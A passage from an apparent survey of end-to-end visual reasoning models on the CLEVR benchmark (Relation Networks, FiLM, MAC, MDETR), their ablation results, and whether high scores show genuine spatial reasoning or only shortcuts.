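Module networks scored highly partly because they learned from programs and partly because their designers had listed the possible operations in advance. Perez, de Vries and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Visual Reasoning Without Strong Priors*, noted that earlier work had assumed visual reasoning needed a specialised design of this kind. End-to-end models, which learn from images, questions and answers without programs, soon weakened that assumption. Relation Networks scored 95.5% on CLEVR, FiLM 97.7% and MAC 98.9%. MDETR, a later system that also learned from boxes around objects, reached 99.7%.

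These scores show that a network can do well on CLEVR without modules, but not how it does so. Researchers investigate this with ablations, in which they remove or change one part of a network, usually retrain it, and compare the scores.

### Relation Networks

Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, built a network that compares every part of the picture with every other part. A small CNN reduces a 128 × 128 picture to an 8 × 8 grid. Each of the 64 cells holds 24 numbers, along with the cell's coordinates. An LSTM turns the question into another list of numbers, *q*. The network then computes its answer as:

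answer = *f*( Σ *g*(*oᵢ*, *oⱼ*, *q*) ), summed over all pairs *i*, *j*

Here *oᵢ* and *oⱼ* are two cells, and *g* is a small network that takes a pair of cells and the question as input. A second small network, *f*, turns the sum into an answer. The sum covers every ordered pair of cells, including each cell paired with itself, so *g* runs 64 × 64 = 4,096 times for every question. It uses the same weights each time, so what it learns about "left of" in one corner of the picture applies everywhere else.

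Santoro and colleagues call the cells "objects", but a cell may contain part of a cube, two cubes or bare ground. Some CLEVR questions also require a system to connect three objects, as in "the sphere that is right of the metal thing that is behind the cube", but *g* receives only two cells at a time. The network must link the two relations in *f*, after it has added together *g*'s outputs for all the pairs.

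The network scored 95.5% on the test set. The spatial attention model, the best system when CLEVR was published, had scored 68.5%, although Santoro and colleagues raised that to 76.6% by tuning the model and training all of it on CLEVR. Johnson and colleagues' module network trained on 18,000 programs scored 95.4%, practically the same as Santoro and colleagues' network, though they claimed to have "greatly" outperformed it.

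In another experiment, Santoro and colleagues replaced the picture with a list of the objects and their positions, colours, shapes, materials and sizes. The network scored 96.4%. Its errors can't come from image recognition, because it received a correct description of every scene. The version that used pictures scored 95.5% on the test set and 96.8% on the validation set, so the list made little difference.

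### Whether the pairs earned the score

Santoro and colleagues described their result as "super-human" and argued that CLEVR is difficult because of relations, rather than language or vision. Their evidence that comparing objects in pairs mattered came from Sort-of-CLEVR, a simpler dataset they made, with six flat coloured shapes in each picture. On questions about relations, such as which shape is closest to the grey one, the Relation Network scored above 94%, while a standard network of similar depth stopped improving at 63%. They did not report the same comparison on CLEVR.

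*The Visual QA Devil in the Details* (Malinowski and Doersch, 2018), which shares a co-author with Santoro's paper, later tested a plain network on CLEVR itself. The network combines the question with each cell, processes every cell separately and adds up the results. In the notation above, it computes *f*(Σ *g*(*oᵢ*, *q*)), without comparing any pairs. It also scored 95.5%. Malinowski and Doersch then changed where the question enters the network.

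| Design | Question enters before the cells are processed | Question enters afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cells processed one at a time | 95.5% | 58.0% |
| Cells processed in pairs | 98.8% | 57.2% |

Combining the question with the image early rather than late raised accuracy by about 40 percentage points in both designs. When they were combined late, comparing pairs didn't help.

Comparing cells in pairs does seem to add a few points. *Learning Visual Question Answering by Bootstrapping Hard Attention* (2018), the source of the 98.8% system in the table, describes networks that keep only some of the cells. With 16 of 64 cells kept, the network that added up the cells scored 89.7% and the one that compared them in pairs scored 93.9%. Larger versions scored 94.7% and 96.9%, respectively.

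A network that makes no explicit comparisons between pairs of places could still answer questions about "left of" if *g* puts the position of the cube in one part of its output and the position of the sphere in another. Both positions would remain in the sum, and *f* could compare them afterwards. Whether or not this is the mechanism, a score of 95.5% is not evidence that a network needs explicit comparisons between pairs.

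### FiLM

FiLM, short for feature-wise linear modulation, is an even more general design. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, used an ordinary CNN and let the question adjust its settings. The CNN represents a picture as 128 feature maps, each a 14 × 14 grid with high values wherever a certain feature appears. A recurrent network reads the question and produces two numbers for each map, a scale γ and a shift β. If *F* is a feature map, the adjusted map is:

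FiLM(*F*) = γ*F* + β

The next operation sets negative values to zero. The network makes these adjustments in four successive blocks, so the question influences the processing of the image through 4 × 128 × 2 = 1,024 numbers.

Suppose that one map responds to red. The table shows its values at three objects in the example scene, with three different settings.

| Object | Original value | γ = 2, β = −1 | γ = 0, β = 0 | γ = −1, β = 1 |
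|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Gray cylinder | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Blue sphere | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The first setting keeps only the red cube, which would suit a question about red things. The second switches the map off, and the third makes it respond to everything that is not red. The trained network used all three kinds of setting. Many of its scales were close to zero, and 36% were negative.

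The same γ and β apply to every cell in a map, so the question cannot directly select a place in the picture. Perez and colleagues therefore gave the network two extra maps giving each cell's horizontal and vertical position. The system scored 97.7% using image features from a CNN that had already learned to classify photographs, and 97.6% when it learned from pixels alone.

| Version of FiLM | Validation accuracy |
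|---|---|
| Full design (average of five runs) | 97.4% |
| Scale only | 96.9% |
| Shift only | 95.9% |
| Adjustment in the first block only | 97.3% |
| No adjustment in any block | 21.4% |
| No position maps and no mixing between cells | 95.3% |

The version without any adjustment does worse than guessing the most common answer for each question type because it never receives the question. The version with one adjustment does almost as well as the version with four. This suggests that the network doesn't need to receive the question again at each step of a program, although it could still carry out several steps after receiving the question once.

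The last row is the most relevant to spatial relations. In that version, the blocks cannot pass information from one cell to another, yet accuracy falls by only about two points. Perez and colleagues concluded that a single cell of the pretrained image features contains enough spatial information to answer most questions. Those features draw on a wide area of the picture, so each cell contains some information about its surroundings.

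The network's mistakes show some limits to what it had learned. Perez and colleagues found that 96.1% of its counting errors were off by one. In one picture, it correctly counted one gray thing and two cyan ones. It then answered "yes" when asked whether there were as many gray things as cyan ones, and "yes" again when asked whether there were fewer. Ordinary code that compared its own two counts could not answer "yes" to both questions. Perez, de Vries and colleagues found that the earlier version of the system, which scored 97.6%, got about 1.5% of questions wrong when their programs had up to 10 steps and about 5.5% wrong when they had 17 or more.

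### How FiLM's training questions matter

FiLM's success with relations also depended on what else was in the training data. In *How clever is the FiLM model, and how clever can it be?*, Kuhnle, Xie and Copestake (2018) trained FiLM to judge whether statements about simple coloured shapes were true. It learned statements about numbers almost perfectly. When they trained it only on statements about relations, such as "A red cross is to the left of a yellow shape", it scored 50.6%, about chance. Restricting the statements to spatial relations didn't help.

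Training FiLM first on spatial statements about scenes with only two shapes, and then on the harder scenes, raised its accuracy to about 95%. Mixing easy and hard statements from the start also sometimes worked, but small changes in the proportions could drop accuracy back to chance.

Kuhnle and colleagues suggest that CLEVR's easier questions similarly help networks learn its harder ones. Mao and colleagues' concept learner also had to start with simple scenes and questions. FiLM's score on CLEVR therefore reflects both the architecture and the training questions, and does not show that the architecture readily learns spatial relations by itself.

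### MAC

*Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (Hudson and Manning, 2018) introduced MAC (memory, attention and composition), a network intended as a compromise between module networks and general-purpose designs. MAC runs for a fixed 12 steps. Every step uses the same kind of cell, with the same weights for most of its operations, instead of a separate module for each function. The cell keeps two lists of 512 numbers, a control state *c* for what to do now and a memory *m* for the result so far.

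Each step *i* has three parts:

1. The control unit gives every word in the question a weight, based on the question and the previous control state. The new control state is the weighted average of the words, *cᵢ* = Σ *aₛwₛ*, where *wₛ* represents a word and *aₛ* is its weight.
2. The read unit compares each cell of a 14 × 14 image grid with the previous memory and the control state. It gives each cell a weight *pₖ* and retrieves the weighted average of the cells, *rᵢ* = Σ *pₖxₖ*, where *xₖ* represents a cell.
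3. The write unit combines what it has retrieved with the old memory to form the new one, *mᵢ* = *W*[*rᵢ*, *mᵢ₋₁*] + *b*, where *W* and *b* are learned.

After the last step, a classifier uses the final memory and the question to choose an answer. For the example question, a sensible sequence would be to select "cube" and retrieve the red cube, then select "metal thing" and "behind" to find the cylinder, and finally select "sphere" and "right" to find the blue sphere. The training data doesn't specify this order, and the network can spread its weights over many words and cells at once.

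MAC scored 98.9%, with less than half of FiLM's error rate. It also learned from less data, scoring 97.6% with half of the training questions, 94.3% with a quarter and 85.5% with a tenth. With a tenth of the questions, FiLM, the attention model and Johnson and colleagues' module network all scored between 49% and 55%. Mao and colleagues' concept learner scored 98.9% with a tenth of the images, but it had the help of hand-written code.

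Hudson and Manning's ablations show how much each part contributed, both with all the training questions and with a tenth of them.

| Version of MAC | All questions | One tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Basic design | 98.9% | 84.5% |
| With two optional additions to the write unit | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Whole question used at each step, without selecting words | 80.7% | 65.0% |
| One state for both control and memory | 93.9% | 64.7% |
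| New memory contains only what the read unit retrieved | 98.2% | 84.5% |
| No control state | 55.6% | 51.5% |

Selecting a few words at each step added 18 points. Keeping control and memory separate mattered less with the full training set but added 20 points with a tenth of it. Combining new information with the old memory made hardly any difference. Without that combination, the old memory still influenced which cells the read unit selected, so the model could still use one result to find the next.

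MAC's accuracy also rose as Hudson and Manning increased the number of steps, with significant gains up to eight. This fits the idea that MAC works through a question in stages, but extra steps also give the network more computation, which it could use in other ways.

### Attention pictures as evidence

Hudson and Manning wrote that CLEVR requires reasoning skills "without allowing any shortcuts around such reasoning", and that MAC's attention maps gave "strong evidence" that the model could follow a chain of relations. In one example, the attention moves from a green ball to the red cylinder on its left, and then to a yellow cylinder. In another, MAC appears to add up two groups of objects.

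These examples show that MAC can shift its attention in a sensible sequence, but they were selected, and Hudson and Manning did not measure how often the attention followed the right objects. Several of the maps also come from networks with three, four or six steps, rather than the 12-step network that scored 98.9%.

Perez and colleagues' evidence for what happens inside FiLM was also mostly visual. They showed pictures in which the features used for the answer came from around the relevant objects, and they plotted the γ and β values for 3,000 questions, with similar sets of values close together. In the first layer, questions about colour formed one group, whether they asked for a colour or compared two. In the last layer, questions were grouped by type. Perez and colleagues took this as a sign that FiLM had learned something like modules by itself. The groups show that FiLM handles different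 questions differently, but a network that relied on shortcuts would have to do that too.

Mascharka and colleagues, who had measured the accuracy of their own network's attention masks, wrote that none of the competing high-scoring models let people inspect their reasoning intuitively. Work on other datasets also gives reason for caution. *Object-Centric Diagnosis of Visual Reasoning* (2020) reports that even accurate models were poor at locating the objects relevant to a question. *Attention in Reasoning* (2022) found that correct attention was strongly linked to correct answers overall, but that models sometimes attended to the wrong object and still answered correctly.

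At least one study has estimated how much each pixel in a CLEVR image contributes to a Relation Network's answer. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, rebuilt the network because the original code was not public, and their version reached 93.3% accuracy. They tested ten estimation methods. For correctly answered questions about a single object, the best method attributed 85% of the contribution to that object, and the worst attributed 9%.

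The 85% figure is encouraging, but Arras and colleagues were testing the methods, and they chose the settings that placed the most weight on the right object. The questions also involved no relations between objects. The figure suggests that the network used the right object when it named a colour or shape, but it doesn't show how the network worked out relations such as "behind".

### MDETR

*MDETR* (Kamath, Singh and colleagues, 2021) brings back some of the help that the other end-to-end models did without. It is based on a transformer, a type of network in which every part of the input can draw on every other part. It combines image features from a pretrained CNN with the output of a pretrained language model. It learns to draw boxes around the objects that a question mentions and to match each box with the words that refer to it. For the example question, it should mark the cube, the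 cylinder and the blue sphere, but not the green sphere.

CLEVR does not include bounding boxes, so Kamath and colleagues calculated them by reconstructing the scenes from their scene graphs. They used the functional programs to identify the objects each question refers to, including those needed only for intermediate steps. MDETR never learns to write a program, but its training data contains part of what the programs specify. They call the method "an in-between", which is more accurate than their later description of it as a system without program supervision.

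MDETR first learned to find objects using a simplified set of questions, in which no two parts of a question refer to the same object, and then learned to answer all the CLEVR questions. It scored 99.7% with both stages but only 68.2% without the first, about the same as the original attention model. The version without the first stage still trained with bounding boxes, so the difference comes from the order of training. Kamath and colleagues did not report a CLEVR score for a version trained without boxes.

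Another ablation shows that a system can identify the right objects and still fail to work out the answer. MDETR normally has separate outputs for numbers, yes/no answers and attributes. When Kamath and colleagues replaced these with a single output, the system found the relevant objects just as well (average precision was 99.0 in both versions), but its accuracy on questions fell to 90.1%.

### Scores by question type

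The end-to-end models did not all improve in the same areas. The table includes Johnson and colleagues' module network, trained on all 700,000 programs, for comparison.

| System | Count | Exist | Compare numbers | Query attribute | Compare attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module network | 92.7% | 97.1% | 98.7% | 98.1% | 98.9% |
| Relation Network | 90.1% | 97.8% | 93.6% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
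| Malinowski and Doersch's plain network | 91.0% | 98.5% | 84.7% | 98.4% | 98.7% |
| FiLM | 94.3% | 99.1% | 96.8% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| MAC | 97.1% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| MDETR | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Every system does worst at either counting or comparing numbers. The plain network and the Relation Network have the same overall score, but the plain network is almost nine points worse at comparing numbers. The Relation Network's pairwise comparison may help with those questions, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

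None of the columns measures spatial relations separately, and all the scores come from test data with the same distribution as the training data. FiLM and MDETR both lose accuracy when cubes and cylinders swap colours. *CLOSURE* (2019) tests FiLM and MAC on unfamiliar forms of question.

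## What a claim of genuine spatial reasoning requires

MAC and NS-VQA both answer about 99% of CLEVR questions correctly, although MAC learned everything from examples and NS-VQA applies hand-written rules. Getting from that figure to the claim that a system can reason about space takes an argument, which researchers seldom write out in full. It has three premises:

1. The score premise: the system answers about 99% of unseen CLEVR questions correctly.
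2. The necessity premise: no system could answer such questions so well without spatial reasoning.
3. The extension premise: success on questions from one generator shows an ability that extends beyond that generator.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a benchmark measurement M supports an inference I only together with some assumptions A, or M ∧ A → I. They compare the steps of the inference to the spans of a bridge, where one failed span can be enough to lose the inference. The conclusion could still be true, since a system may reason about space well even if its CLEVR score is poor evidence that it does.

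The score premise is the safest of the three, and the other two need different evidence. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a test score predicts performance on more questions of the same kind if the test data are independent of the system, randomly sampled from one distribution, and numerous enough. If CLEVR's 149,988 test questions were independent of each other, a score of 99% would be accurate to within about 0.05 percentage points. Ten questions share each picture, so the real margin is wider, but even 15,000 independent questions would keep it below 0.2 points.

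| Evidence | Premise it bears on |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the standard test | Score |
| Success of rules that ignore the image or part of the question | Necessity |
| Answers before and after an irrelevant change to the scene | Necessity |
| The steps between question and answer | Necessity |
| Swapped colours, new forms of question, questions that people wrote | Extension |
| Other scenes, relations and viewpoints | Extension |

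Hudson and Manning relied on the necessity premise when they wrote that CLEVR leaves no shortcuts around reasoning.

### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every training star appeared in the top right or bottom left, and every moon in the top left or bottom right. At least three features distinguished the two groups: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to use location, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

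No test with the original layout could have distinguished the three rules, however many pictures it contained. CLEVR is also an in-distribution test, so its size supports the score premise but not the necessity premise.

Geirhos and colleagues also warn against assuming that a system which performs like a person must work like a person. They describe rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls but were smelling the paint. Adapting a principle from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, they advise never crediting a system with a high-level ability if a shortcut adequately explains its performance. A shortcut that would score 60% on CLEVR does not adequately explain a score of 99%.

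### What the test is supposed to measure

Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test score reflects the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the idea to language models and divides it into several parts. A test has face validity if it looks like a sensible test of the ability, and content validity if its tasks cover all the important aspects of that ability. It has convergent validity if its scores agree with scores on tests of similar abilities, and discriminant validity if they do not agree with scores on tests of different ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) looks for convergent and discriminant validity across 56 benchmarks.

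All of this presupposes a definition of the ability. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half had a contested definition or none. CLEVR defines "left" and "behind" exactly, but "spatial reasoning" is a looser term, and researchers have used it for at least five things:

- Correct answers within the distribution. The system answers new questions of the familiar kinds about new scenes of the familiar kind.
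- Relative position. It finds what is right of the sphere by comparing positions with the sphere's, and doesn't simply look in the right half of the picture.
- Systematic generalisation. It handles new combinations of parts that it already knows.
- Stable answers. Its answer stays the same when the scene changes in ways that don't affect the correct answer.
- Correct intermediate steps. It finds the right objects and relations on the way to the answer.

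The idea of systematicity comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They observed that people who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book might know one sentence and not the other, because each entry is separate. They thought animals were systematic too, and doubted that any animal could learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle but never the one in which the triangle is larger. From this they argued that thoughts must be built from reusable parts, and that the neural networks of their day could not explain the human mind.

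One can use their test without accepting their conclusion about networks. Systematicity, as they define it, concerns how words combine and not how many words someone knows, so a CLEVR system that has never encountered the word "between" does not fail the test by misunderstanding it. A system that handles "the same size as the cube" and "left of the sphere", but fails when a question combines them in a new way, is not fully systematic. *CLOSURE* applies this standard to CLEVR.

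A model that reasons about space should give the same answer when a scene changes in ways irrelevant to the question. In *Measuring CLEVRness*, Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2022) give the example of the question "Is there a box between two spheres?" If the box moves but stays between the spheres, the answer should remain "yes". They check that a change to a CLEVR scene is irrelevant by rerunning the question's functional program on the altered scene graph.

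### One scene, four systems

A scene has a red cube, a green sphere and a blue cube at positions −1, 0 and 1, from left to right, where 0 is the middle of the picture. Four imaginary systems all correctly answer "blue" to the question "What color is the cube that is right of the sphere?" Two further tests show how the systems differ. In one, all three objects move two units to the left and the question stays the same. In the other, only the sphere moves, to −2, and the question becomes "How many cubes are right of the sphere?"

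| System's rule | Original scene | All objects moved | Sphere moved, counting question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the cube in the right half of the picture | blue | finds no cube | 1 (wrong) |
| Choose the rightmost cube | blue | blue | 1 (wrong) |
| Compare each cube with the sphere, but only in questions about colour | blue | blue | no answer |
| Compare each cube with the sphere in any question | blue | blue | 2 |

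The half-picture rule gives a correct answer without using relative position. The system that compares positions only in colour questions uses relative position and goes through the right steps, but it isn't systematic.

The rightmost-cube rule never fails on the original question. CLEVR's generator accepts "the cube that is right of the sphere" only when exactly one cube is right of the sphere. That cube must be the rightmost one, because any cube further right would also be right of the sphere. A system can therefore always choose the rightmost cube and ignore the sphere.

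The same trick works on longer chains. For the earlier question about the sphere right of the metal thing behind the cube, the system can answer correctly by picking the rightmost sphere, which is blue, without finding the metal thing or the cube. The trick doesn't work for counting, for yes/no questions about existence, or for descriptions that join two relations with "and". A trained network may not have learned the trick, but the fact that it works for some attribute questions makes the necessity premise false as stated. A system that uses it still compares the positions of objects, so it does use relative position, but it skips most of the steps that the question describes.

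Stable answers are neither necessary nor sufficient for spatial reasoning. A system that answers "blue" to every question is perfectly stable but does no spatial reasoning. Another system might compare positions correctly but mistake a blue cube for a purple one whenever a shiny cylinder stands beside it. Its answers would change because it misidentifies the color, even though it applies "right of" correctly.

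### A horse, a table and a program

Clever Hans's score was real and repeatable. Pfungst (1911, *Clever Hans*) showed the horse cards with numbers on them. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did. With large blinders on, Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. He was responding to a slight upward jerk of the questioner's head once the taps reached the right number.

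A wider range of questions would not have exposed this. Hans also seemed to add, spell and recognise musical notes, as long as the questioner knew the answer. Asking about new subjects did not test the extension premise, because the same cue was present in every subject. The cue also had to be removed thoroughly. Earlier trials used blinders that were too small, which led some observers to conclude that the horse did not need to see anyone.

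Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines a machine that finds its replies in a look-up table of every sensible conversation up to an hour long. It would converse as well as a person, but Block holds that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since its programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

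A lookup table covering every possible CLEVR scene and question would give correct and stable answers, respect relative position and handle every combination of familiar phrases. It would lack only the intermediate steps, so anyone who denies that it reasons must hold that a system's internal processes matter. Philosophers disagree about whether they do. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the fault in his lookup-table machine lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) treats behavioural tests as evidence about internal processes, but accepts that some of these tests could not expose a machine like Block's.

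*Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a look-up table can reproduce any finite function, but in practice the table can be too large to build. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that one covering 100-word conversations in a 10,000-word vocabulary would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. A table for CLEVR would be much smaller but still far too large. A row of ten objects, each one of 96 kinds, allows 96¹⁰ possibilities from left to right, and each of these allows 10! orders from front to back. That makes about 2 × 10²⁶ scenes, without counting the different questions about each, and the training set has 70,000. A score of 99% on new scenes is therefore good evidence that a system has not just memorised answers, but it does not rule out a compact shortcut such as the rightmost-cube rule, which takes up almost no space.

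NS-VQA contains a real example of the hand-written program. Given a correct scene table and a correct program for the question, this code gets every relation right by construction. That part of the system meets all five senses of spatial reasoning, but many people would still hesitate to say it reasons.

Block's argument doesn't justify the hesitation. Block accepts that a machine can have its own intelligence if its designers build in general principles, and objects only if they supply the individual answers. The programmers of NS-VQA wrote one comparison that works for all cubes, without thinking about any particular one. The hesitation makes more sense as a doubt about learning, because none of the five senses is defined by where an ability came from.

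### How little space CLEVR covers

Even a system that reasoned spatially in all five senses on CLEVR would have shown only a narrow ability. Only the objects' left-to-right and front-to-back orders affect the answers, so the questions can distinguish just 24 × 24 = 576 arrangements of four different objects.

A system that recognised the objects and understood the questions could score 100% on CLEVR without any grasp of distance, containment or other viewpoints. For example, the objects labelled "left of the cube" in CLEVR are behind the cube for someone looking across the scene from its right-hand edge.

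CLEVR has weak content validity as a test of spatial reasoning in general, but much better content validity as a test of comparing positions from one viewpoint. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a trade-off in which more general inferences need stronger conditions, and stronger conditions need more evidence.

### Whether the bar keeps rising

These distinctions invite the complaint that critics want a different test now that systems have passed this one. The complaint has some substance, because one of Geirhos and colleagues' conditions for a good test of generalisation is that most current models struggle with it. Someone who kept applying that condition would never have to admit that a machine had succeeded.

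The remedy is to define the claim before running the test. Kuhnle (2020), in *Evaluating visually grounded language capabilities using microworlds*, asks how one would check whether a system can count. Most people would make pictures with different numbers of objects, add distractors, and see whether the system could tell six from seven, rather than collect pictures from the internet and average its score on whatever "how many" questions came with them. Kuhnle proposes tests like programmers' unit tests, each checking one well-defined ability and giving a result as close as possible to pass or fail.

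The history of CLEVR also answers part of the complaint. Fodor and Pylyshyn described systematicity in 1988. Johnson and colleagues separated relative from absolute position, and tested new combinations of colour and shape, in the 2016 paper that introduced the dataset, before any system had scored near the maximum. The complaint is fairer for the CLOSURE questions and Mouselinos and colleagues' rearranged scenes, which came later, although both apply standards that could have been stated in 2016. Even if people agree on a sense of "spatial reasoning", they still have to decide how high a score counts as a pass.

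People also take shortcuts, and they scored only 92.6% on CLEVR. Geirhos and colleagues describe a student who learns a chapter by rote and gets a better mark than a classmate who tried to understand it. The same standard should apply to people and models. If the Mechanical Turk workers had used the rightmost-cube rule, their answers would not show that they had found the sphere either.

But a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a weaker grasp of the relations. Fodor and Pylyshyn note that people often handle language better with more time, more motivation or a pencil and paper, which suggests that some of their errors come from limited memory and attention. One could give the workers more time and see whether their counting improved, but more time would not help FiLM, which does the same computation on every run.

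The standard also should not require a machine to work as people do. Block imagines Martians who behave just like humans but process information differently, and thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. Defining spatial reasoning as taking correct intermediate steps carries the most risk of this mistake, if "correct" means following CLEVR's own program function by function. A system that compared all the objects at once could be reasoning just as well, as long as its method would still give the right answer if the sphere were somewhere else.

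## Shortcuts inside the standard CLEVR test

A system can answer "What color is the cube that is right of the sphere?" by choosing the rightmost cube, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it followed every step in the question. How much this weakens a high score depends on how many CLEVR questions allow shortcuts and how often those shortcuts give the right answer. In their 2016 paper, Johnson and colleagues used the scene graphs and functional programs to look for several kinds of shortcut. The best system they could test scored 68.5%, so their findings may not apply to systems that score 99%.

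### Answering without the picture

The table compares the two methods that were given no image in the 2016 experiments with the attention model from the same experiments and the 2017 module network that scored 96.9% overall.

| Question type | Most common answer | Question-only LSTM | Attention model | Module network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does something exist? | 50% | 61% | 71% | 97% |
| How many? | 35% | 42% | 52% | 93% |
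| Are two counts equal? | 51% | 63% | 60% | 98% |
| Is one count smaller? | 52% | 73% | 82% | 99% |
| Is one count larger? | 50% | 71% | 74% | 99% |
| Size of an object | 50% | 50% | 87% | 99% |
| Colour of an object | 12% | 13% | 81% | 98% |
| Material of an object | 49% | 51% | 88% | 98% |
| Shape of an object | 33% | 33% | 85% | 97% |
| Do two objects share an attribute? | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | 98% or more |

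The wording of attribute questions does not help a model guess the answer. There are two sizes, two materials, three shapes and eight colours, so random guesses would be right 50%, 50%, 33.3% and 12.5% of the time, and the LSTM's scores are within about a point of these. Rejection sampling, which keeps the answers in each question family about equally common, worked well for these questions.

It worked less well for questions about existence and number. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the length of a description gives a clue to the answer. Each extra adjective can only rule objects out, so a longer description makes "no" more likely. If a scene has ten objects chosen at random, the chance that at least one is red is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or about 74%. The chance that at least one is a large red metal cube is 1 − (95/96)¹⁰, or about 10%.

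Balancing the answers within a family does not remove this clue, because the same family contains both short and long descriptions. Suppose half the questions in a family have short descriptions and 60% of their answers are "yes", while the other half have long descriptions and 40% of their answers are "yes". The family as a whole is balanced, but a system that answers "yes" to short descriptions and "no" to long ones will be right 60% of the time, about as often as the LSTM was.

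Longer descriptions lead to smaller counts for the same reason. Counts are also uneven overall, and always giving the most common of the eleven possible answers is right 35% of the time. When a question compares two counts, the LSTM can guess that the longer description fits fewer objects. Another result from the 2016 experiments supports this explanation. A method that averaged the word vectors of the whole question scored only 54% on "fewer" questions and 49% on "more" questions, although it also had the picture. Averaging mixes the two descriptions, so it doesn't preserve which one was longer.

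The LSTM scored 46.8% overall, five points more than the method that always gave the most common answer. Weighted by their share of the dataset, existence, counting and number comparison questions account for about 4.6 of those points. A question-only LSTM scored a similar 48.8% overall on the open-ended questions about photographs in *VQA* (2015), where a system can guess the colour of a banana without seeing it. Models can still answer 49–60% of the questions in *HumanVQA* (2026) correctly without the image.

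### Questions that also appear in training

The CLEVR test set has 140,352 different questions, and 17,335 of them (about 12%) also occur in the training set. The repeated questions come with new pictures, so the correct answers may differ. For example, the answer to "How many red things are there?" could be 2 for a training picture and 5 for a test picture. A system could at most learn which answers usually go with that question. The question-only LSTM could learn this too, so its 46.8% accuracy already includes much of what a system could gain this way.

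The overlap matters more for the language part of the task. A question's program stays the same when the picture changes, so a program generator that has memorised a training question can reproduce its program without interpreting the words, though the model still has to run that program on a new scene.

### Questions that need fewer steps than they state

CLEVR's generator rejects most questions in which a relation is unnecessary for picking out an object, but a system can still pick the wrong object and give the right answer. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" Their scene has a small brown cube at the front, a gray cylinder behind it, and a large brown cube at the back. The question needs "behind the cylinder" to specify one of the two cubes, but the answer is brown for either cube.

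"CLEVR: A Diagnostic Dataset for Compositional Language and Elementary Visual Reasoning" defines a question's effective question as the shortest version that still gives the same answer. The search for it starts with the innermost function of the question's program and works outwards. Each step replaces a function's input with the whole scene, which removes the functions that produced that input, and then runs the shortened program.

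Shortened programs often refer to several objects where the original referred to one, so three rules have to change. `unique` returns whatever set it receives. `relate` returns every object that has the relation to at least one object it receives. A query returns the set of every value it finds, and the answer counts as unchanged only if that set contains only the original answer.

| Program | Objects that reach the query | Result |
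|---|---|---|
| `query_color(unique(filter_shape(cube, relate(behind, unique(filter_shape(cylinder, scene()))))))` | large cube | brown |
| `query_color(unique(filter_shape(cube, relate(behind, unique(scene())))))` | large cube | brown |
| `query_color(unique(filter_shape(cube, relate(behind, scene()))))` | large cube | brown |
| `query_color(unique(filter_shape(cube, scene())))` | both cubes | brown |
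| `query_color(unique(scene()))` | all three objects | brown and gray |

In the second and third programs, `relate` returns every object that is behind another object, here the cylinder and the large cube, and the shape filter then removes the cylinder. The fourth program keeps both cubes and still returns only brown. The fifth removes too many functions and returns two colours. The question therefore reduces to "What color is the cube?", which needs four functions instead of seven.

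A system can skip even more of the steps in longer questions. One of Johnson and colleagues' examples asks for the shape of a large object to the left of a certain cylinder, which the question identifies using another cylinder and a purple object. In that picture, every large object to the left of any cylinder is a cylinder, so it doesn't matter which cylinder the system finds.

On attribute queries, Johnson and colleagues found that stated size, which ranged up to 20 functions, had no apparent effect on accuracy, but every model made more errors as effective size increased. They analysed questions with same-attribute relations separately because those have at most 10 functions. On these questions, accuracy stayed level or rose as stated size increased, and again fell as effective size increased.

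A correct answer to a 20-function question is therefore not evidence that a system got all 20 steps right. But effective size only measures how few of a question's steps are enough to reach the correct answer. It does not give a system a rule for skipping the others, because a system without the scene graph and the correct answer cannot find the effective question and so cannot know which words it can safely ignore.

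Pruning also misses some shortcuts. For example, a scene might have a purple cylinder, a red cube, a green sphere and a blue cube in a row from left to right, with the question "What color is the cube that is right of the sphere?" Without the sphere, the question would be about any cube that is right of something. Both cubes are right of the purple cylinder, so the answer would change from blue to red and blue, and pruning has to keep the whole question. But a system can still answer correctly by picking the rightmost cube, without looking at the sphere.

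### Looking in one half of the picture

Johnson and colleagues also tested for a cruder use of position, which they call absolute spatial reasoning. A system does this when it uses an object's place in the picture instead of its position relative to another object. Their example is a question about the material of a purple cube "in front of the yellow metal sphere". If there is only one purple cube in the lower half of the picture, a system can find it there and ignore the sphere.

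To detect questions that allow this, they changed `relate` to ignore the object it receives and ran each program again. The new version returns everything in the front half of the image for "in front", everything in the left half for "left", and so on. If the answer stays the same, the question requires only absolute spatial reasoning.

The two scenes below show how the test works. The numbers are made-up positions from front to back, with negative numbers in the front half.

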